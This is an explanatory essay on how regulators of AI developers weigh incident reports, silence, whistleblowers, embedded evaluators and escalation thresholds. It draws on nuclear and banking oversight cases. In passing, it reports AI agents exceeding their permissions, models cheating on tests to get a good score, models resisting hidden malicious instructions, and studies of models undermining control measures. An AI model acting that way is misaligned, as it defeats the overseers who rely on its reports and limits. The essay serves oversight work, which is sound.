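Suppose Corvane searches a million of its agents' runs and reports 20 in which an agent exceeded its permissions. A rival searches 10,000 runs and reports one. Corvane reported 20 times as many incidents, but its rate is 20 per million runs and the rival's is 100 per million. The rival's rate is very uncertain, because one incident in 10,000 runs is consistent with a true rate of anything from about 3 to 560 per million. Corvane's higher count therefore doesn't show that its agents are worse, and the overseer can't tell from these figures which company's are.

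A search also misses some incidents. To correct for this, the overseer can estimate:

true number of incidents = incidents found ÷ (share of runs searched × share of incidents that a search catches)

The developer usually knows the share of runs searched. An evaluator can plant incidents in the logs and measure the share that the search catches. Another method is to have two teams search the same runs separately. Suppose one team finds 20 incidents, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first team caught two-thirds of the second team's incidents. If it caught the same share of all incidents, the true total is about 30. The estimate will be too low if both teams search for the same keywords, because they will miss the same incidents.

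Uncorrected comparisons of incident counts can be misleading. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. Anthropic had only six bad runs, but they amounted to one in 23,500. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of runs, so even if all 80 incidents came from that review, OpenAI's rate would be at most one in 25 million. That doesn't make OpenAI's agents a thousand times safer, because most runs at either company probably gave an agent no way to reach outside systems. The overseer should also check how many of the 80 came from OpenAI's own disclosures, since those are already in the ledger.

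Giving every developer's models the same tests avoids the problem. The testing company Gray Swan began publishing such comparisons in late 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often models cheated to get a good score across 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose disclosed incidents had dominated the year's news, took the top seven places. The order changed in another test, where Google's newest models resisted hidden malicious instructions best, although its smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash had cheated 62.8% of the time in the first test. Cheating on a task is also different from breaking into a website, so these results can't replace an incident record.

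Silence is easier to interpret when the law requires disclosure. Suppose comparable developers report an average of three incidents a year and Corvane reports none. A developer with that average would report none in only about 5% of years. Corvane may have safer agents, may not be looking for incidents, or may be hiding them. The regulator can ask Corvane to sign a statement that it found no incidents, including how many runs it searched and how it searched them. Corvane would then have to admit it if it had searched very little, and to hide an incident it would have to lie in writing, which would be much more serious than silence if anyone found out.

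A developer's silence about incidents below the legal threshold is still very weak evidence that none occurred. The Medicare breach injured nobody and exposed no patient records, so it would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident under California's law.

### Employees who speak out

Employees can report what a company leaves out, but how many do depends on how free they are to speak. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy, and it had done so only after journalists revealed clauses that restricted criticism by former staff. A year later the institute judged Meta's written policy reasonable but criticised the company for enforcing an agreement with similar restrictions. If former employees could lose money by speaking, their silence is almost no evidence that the company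 is sound.

The overseer should also compare the number of accusations with the number of people who could have made them. Suppose one employee in 1,000 makes a serious public accusation each year, even at a sound developer. On average, a company with 5,000 staff would face five accusations a year, and one with 200 staff would face one every five years.

The content of accusations usually matters more than their number. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill all humans, and later pledged to donate his equity. The pledge suggests that he meant what he said. But someone who holds that view about AI in general could leave even the most careful developer, so his warning is weak evidence of whether Anthropic's conduct has changed. An overseer can more easily check an employee's report that a named manager overruled the testers on a particular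 day. That report becomes much stronger if a colleague from another team independently describes the same incident.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators could check many of these things if they worked inside the company with access to its records. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, tried this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI said it had since fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. The public got a summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. The company could remove sensitive passages,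 and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". In November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the measures meant to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will analyse models during training.

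This is less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A worried employee might well keep quiet as a result. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

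Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and its choice of evaluators but argued that it didn't fulfil Altman's promise. He also noticed that OpenAI had linked the programme to a voluntary agreement with the White House instead of to that promise. The ledger should list the promise as partly kept, with a date to check it again.

Evaluators with good access could answer questions that the public record leaves open:

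| Question | What the public record shows | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic weaken its promise to pause? | Yes | – |
| Would the old promise soon have forced a pause? | Unclear | Anthropic's risk assessments from early 2026 |
| Did OpenAI delay its notice to Australia? | Yes, by at least 29 days | – |
| Why did it take that long? | Only OpenAI's explanation | Internal messages from those 29 days |
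| Whose agents break the rules most often? | Unclear, because the counts aren't comparable | Runs searched, search methods and results at each developer |
| Did the pauses make the models safer? | Unclear | The same tests before and after |

Evaluators in the current programme have little chance of answering the questions about motive, because nobody in it can read internal messages. A company can also prepare more easily for a short visit than for a permanent presence. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers of Apollo's reports should at least be able to tell what the team was not allowed to see.

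## When should accumulated signs lead to action?

At the end of the year, Corvane's regulator put the probability of failing tests at 5% to 9%, depending on how much weight it gave to the spring trouble. Whether that is low enough to leave Corvane alone depends on how much harm would come from acting unnecessarily and how much from failing to act when needed.

### The simplest threshold

Suppose the regulator must either act or do nothing. If it acts and Corvane is sound, the needless action costs C. If it does nothing and Corvane is failing, the missed problem costs L more than it would have cost with action. Let p be the probability that Corvane is failing. Doing nothing then costs pL on average, and acting costs (1 − p)C. Acting is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means:

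p > C / (C + L)

If a missed problem does 20 times as much harm as a needless inquiry, the threshold for opening an inquiry is a 1/21 chance that there is a problem, or about 5%. A regulator that acts at exactly 5% will find nothing wrong in 19 inquiries out of 20, but opening all 20 will still have been the right decision.

The threshold depends only on how much worse a missed problem is than a needless halt, but L, the harm from a missed problem, is usually a guess. If a missed problem is 5 times as bad as a needless halt, the threshold is 17%, and if it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The formula stops being useful for the worst AI harms. If a missed problem is 10,000 times as bad, the threshold is 0.01%, and with a base rate of 2%, every developer exceeds it before the regulator has reviewed any evidence. The question is then whether anyone should build such systems, and Corvane's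 late reports have little bearing on that.

### Why cheap steps come first

A regulator usually has more choices than acting or doing nothing. In this invented example, a failing test programme at Corvane would eventually cause £100 million of harm, and stronger steps prevent more of it:

| Step | Cost if Corvane is sound | Harm avoided if it is failing | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a letter with questions | £20,000 | £2 million | 1% |
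| Visit unannounced and plant faults in the tests | £500,000 | £20 million | 2.6% |
| Delay the next release until outsiders repeat the tests | £10 million | £60 million | 19% |
| Halt sales of the chatbot | £100 million | £90 million | 75% |

Each threshold in the last column is for choosing a step over the milder one above it. Choosing the delay instead of the visit adds £9.5 million to the cost of a mistake and avoids another £40 million of harm, so the threshold is 9.5 / (9.5 + 40), or 19%.

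At 5% or 9%, the regulator should make the visit. If it had wrongly treated the ten bad reports as independent, its estimate before November would have been 54%, and it would have delayed a release, costing a company that was probably sound £10 million.

Small steps also produce information. Suppose the regulator visits a developer to test whether it can find planted faults, and that 80 in 100 failing developers would miss most of them, compared with 5 in 100 sound ones. A bad result would raise the regulator's estimate of the chance that the developer is failing from 9% to 61%, which justifies delaying the release. A good result would lower it to 2%, and the regulator could go back to sending letters. The visit is worth making partly because either result would change what the regulator does next.

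### How American nuclear inspectors step up and down

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used a ladder of responses for commercial reactors since 2000. Inspectors grade each finding by its importance for safety: Green for very low, White for low, Yellow for moderate and Red for high. Operators also report numerical indicators every quarter, which get the same colours. The current rules, in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), put each plant in one of five columns:

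| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the operator identified itself | Routine inspections |
| 2 | Any other White results | Checks the operator's explanation and repairs |
| 3 | One Yellow | Inspects more widely, including whether the plant's safety culture contributed |
| 4 | Two or more Yellows, or one Red | Inspects in depth and gets written commitments |
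| 5 | Unacceptable performance | Orders a shutdown |

Under the rules, a good latest reading does not cancel earlier warnings. A finding counts until the operator passes a follow-up inspection. If an indicator turns White and returns to Green before that inspection, the NRC opens a "parallel" White finding, so the plant stays in Column 2.

The NRC counts a finding from the start of the quarter in which inspectors raised it, although grading it may take months. So if two Yellow findings overlapped, the plant goes to Column 4 even if the operator fixed one before the NRC finished grading the other. If an indicator and a finding have the same underlying cause, the NRC doesn't count both.

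The NRC deliberately makes leaving Column 4 slow, because real improvement typically takes longer than several quarters. The operator must carry out its written commitments, and the NRC may continue some of the extra oversight for two more years. But a lesser finding no longer counts against a plant once the plant passes the follow-up inspection, so an operator could receive one White finding after another, fix each in turn and never move beyond Column 2.

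Until May 2026, small findings could add up, so that three White results in one area of performance put a plant in Column 3, just as one Yellow did. The NRC staff's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) proposed ending this, arguing that each White finding should get a response in proportion to its own importance. It noted that no plant had reached Column 3 through accumulated White results since 2015, but conceded that a plant with persistent problems might stay in Column 2 for too long under the change.

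The commissioners approved the change in January 2026, but not unanimously (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). Crowell disagreed, suggesting that perhaps no plant had collected three White findings in those ten years because the rule was working (*Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*). Marzano thought the decision was premature because the NRC was about to stop counting White findings that operators identified themselves, and three of the remaining kind might be a better sign of decline than three were before (*Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045*).

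The ten quiet years can't settle this, because they would be about as likely whether the rule was unnecessary or a good deterrent. The staff's paper has better evidence on whether small findings mean more together. The NRC also sorts findings by cause, such as human error or a failure to fix known problems. Plants with enough findings of one kind to form a "theme" were at least twice as likely as other plants to leave Column 1 within a year, and nearly twice as likely to have an event that could have led to an accident.

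A theme doesn't move a plant to another column, however. The NRC currently identifies a theme when a plant has, within 12 months, either 20 findings about human performance or 12 about identifying and fixing problems. It then mentions the theme in its next assessment letter. The NRC normally opens a formal issue only when the same theme has appeared in three consecutive assessments, which happened twice between 2015 and the staff's 2025 paper. Under the more sensitive rule in force before 2015, the same findings would have formed 89 themes, half of them lasting for only one assessment. Operators had apparently dealt with many of these problems before the NRC needed to act.

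The numbers 20 and 12 may soon mean something different, because new guidance on screening inspectors' observations took effect on 18 May 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). If fewer observations now become findings, plants will form fewer themes without being any safer.

### Good ratings and a corroded reactor

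In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in cooling water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch.

The NRC had rated the plant favourably, and its staff considered the operator a good performer. But signs of the leak had accumulated for about three years. Boric acid and rust clogged the filters in the radiation monitors, and by 2001 workers were changing them every other day or so instead of once a month. Workers also had to clean acid off the air coolers repeatedly. Unexplained leakage of cooling water had risen, though it stayed well below the limit of one gallon a minute. Engineers blamed leaky joints above the lid, which were a known nuisance and could explain each of these signs.

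The ratings could stay Green despite the damage because the indicators measured other things, or measured the damage too coarsely. A leak below the permitted limit is rated Green no matter how long it has been growing. A cumulative chart of leakage or of filter changes might have raised an alarm much earlier.

The NRC also had reason for concern from outside the plant, because inspectors had found cracks at several reactors of similar design. In August 2001 the agency asked operators of vulnerable plants to inspect their reactors by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator wanted to wait for its refuelling shutdown at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant for inspection, then agreed to a compromise date of 16 February. The agency's inspector general later criticised it for informally requiring absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut a plant. Under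 the formula above, that is a threshold of 100%, which would make sense only if missing a problem did no harm.

### A bank with 31 open warnings

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023 after depositors tried to withdraw most of their money within two days. The Federal Reserve (2023), which supervised the bank, reviewed its own work and concluded that its supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action".

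When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. In 2021 examiners found basic weaknesses in its plans for raising cash in a crisis, yet they kept rating its cash management as satisfactory. In 2022 they lowered its governance rating and began to draft an informal enforcement agreement, but they had still not finished it more than seven months later. They also planned to lower its rating for interest-rate risk, but the bank failed before they did so.

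The review blamed the delay partly on a habit of collecting more supporting evidence until everyone agreed. Supervisors described pressure to meet a higher burden of proof and to reduce the burden on banks. Michael Barr, who led the review, favoured stricter supervision and had taken office only in 2022, so he had some reason to blame the policy he inherited. The review described the bank as an outlier in some respects. A supervisor who acted forcefully against every bank with a long list of warnings would have disrupted many that survived.

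An overseer can avoid needless delay by asking, before it orders another inquiry, which results would change its decision. If every likely result would leave the probability of failure on the same side of the threshold for acting, the inquiry only delays the decision. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer is failing, and a failing developer does £5 million of harm a month. Each month of waiting then costs £2.5 million on average, so the new evidence has to be worth more than that to justify the wait.

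### What false alarms cost

Acting at low probabilities produces many false alarms, and people may stop heeding warnings. Israel's partial mobilisation in the spring of 1973 is the usual military example, but tornado warnings provide better evidence. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms.

Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of false alarms, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. Places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that the study didn't capture, and later surveys found no such effect. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed over 4,000 people in the south-eastern states. The actual false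 alarm rate in people's counties had no relation to how often they believed warnings were false, and it didn't predict whether they took shelter.

An overseer, by contrast, reports to a board or a minister who hears from the same few people every month and will remember who was wrong. The overseer can allow for this by adding the harm from lost trust to C, the harm of a needless action. In the example with harms of 1 and 20, suppose each false alarm makes the audience 10 percentage points more likely to ignore the next real warning. If a real problem eventually comes, that adds 10% of 20, or 2, to C, and the threshold rises from 5% to 3/23, or 13%.

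Most of that harm comes from announcing an alarm, though, and a regulator can write to Corvane without announcing one. The wording of a warning also matters. In experiments by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), people deciding whether to treat roads against ice followed the advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of freezing. Reducing false alarms made less difference. If a regulator tells a minister "there is about a one in ten chance that Corvane's testing is failing, so we are going to check", a clean result doesn't refute that claim.

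### Should overseers wait for confirmed events?

There is a serious case for acting only on confirmed events. A company accused of a specific breach can produce documents and contest it, but it would struggle to disprove that several innocent events form a worrying pattern. Companies can also plan better when a published list sets out which breaches will lead to action. A regulator bound by such a list is harder for politicians to pressure. Without one, they can point to odd events in the file of a developer they dislike or explain away similar events for one they favor.

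A rule that counts weak signals can also punish the companies that look hardest for their own mistakes. For this reason, the NRC exempted White findings that operators identify themselves. Its staff estimated that about a fifth of past White findings would have qualified, but admitted that the exemption could hide a decline.

The usual reply is that an inquiry isn't a punishment. Corvane loses no rights when it answers a letter, and the regulator can still require proof before it imposes a fine. At Davis-Besse and Silicon Valley Bank, officials required almost as much proof to look harder or order repairs as they would have needed to impose a punishment.

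This reply works well for letters and visits but less well for the stronger steps. Delaying a release costs Corvane £10 million whether or not anyone calls it a penalty, and news of an inquiry can frighten customers. The overseer can answer much of the objection by publishing in advance which patterns lead to which step, and by letting the developer respond before any expensive step. It can also make exceptions visible. In the NRC's system, a response outside the normal range for a column needs approval from the agency's top official, who must inform the commissioners.

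### What AI incident laws count

The main AI laws mostly require developers to report incidents one at a time:

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Do patterns count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | A serious incident, such as a death, or a "widespread infringement" | 2 to 15 days | In part |
| EU Code of Practice, for the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, longer for other harms | Only as background to an incident |
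| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety incident | 72 hours | No |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the deadlines in the Code and the two state laws as part of a growing international agreement on emergency preparedness. There is less agreement about patterns of warning signs.

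The EU AI Act comes closest to a rule based on patterns. A "widespread infringement" can consist of similar unlawful acts by one operator in at least three member states at the same time. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to keep collecting and analysing data on how their systems perform, but they don't have to report unusual data that fall short of a serious incident.

California's law goes furthest in the other direction by defining a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Sixty similar incidents with one death each wouldn't meet that definition, although the developer might have to report some of them separately. The developers' quarterly risk assessments give an overseer more evidence, but the law doesn't say how to combine it.

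Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, compared the EU Act and SB 53 with their own escalation procedure. They warned that rules for single incidents can miss harms visible only across many events, such as large-scale manipulation or psychological harm. In their procedure, a few events, including model theft and help with weapons of mass destruction, lead to immediate escalation. For other incidents, the assessor first decides whether to judge the event alone or as part of a group, then rates its severity on a five-level scale. A near miss can justify an alert if it reveals a weakness that other developers may share.

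Such a rule must define which incidents belong together. Grouping them increases the harm to be weighed but reduces the number of independent pieces of evidence. If one faulty update to Corvane's chatbot injures 40 people, the regulator should add up the 40 injuries to judge how severe the harm is, but count them as roughly one event when judging how careful Corvane is, because they have one cause.

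Somebody also has to be able to see the pattern, and Gomez and Machado found that this would require developers to share data under common definitions. Even that might not be enough, because some state-run influence campaigns left no sign in any developer's systems, and only intelligence agencies and journalists discovered them.

### A review routine

An overseer can do much of this without new legal powers by following the same steps each time a report arrives.

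1. **Bring the dated record up to date.** Enter good news, missed deadlines and expected reports that never came, each under the date when it happened.
2. **Write down a judgement before opening the new report.** Give a probability, the main reasons for it, and the result that would change the next step.
3. **Judge the report's strength.** Find out who arranged the evidence and how easily a failing developer could have produced it, and check whether it overlaps with anything already in the record.
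4. **State the update.** "From 17% to 9%, because the evaluator had full access for two weeks" is enough.
5. **Take the step that the new probability justifies,** or write down why not.
6. **Say what would close the alarm,** and don't close it until that has happened.

The second step matters because people misremember what they used to think. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth (1975) asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon's visits to Peking and Moscow in 1972. Afterwards, most students remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they believed had happened. A regulator that reads November's evaluation first may likewise come to believe it was never very worried about Corvane.

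Staff should also practise the routine. Somani and colleagues recommended regular exercises for developers' own escalation procedures, and Gomez and Machado found that walking through real incidents showed that some thresholds were hard to apply.

The regulator records its 17% estimate for Corvane, then opens the November report and lowers the estimate to 9%. That is still well above the 2.6% at which an unannounced visit is worthwhile, so the regulator plans one for January. It will close the alarm if Corvane's tests catch most of the planted faults and Corvane can show what happened in February and what it has changed since. If Corvane passes the visit but can't explain February, the regulator will keep the alarm open and set a date for a second visit.
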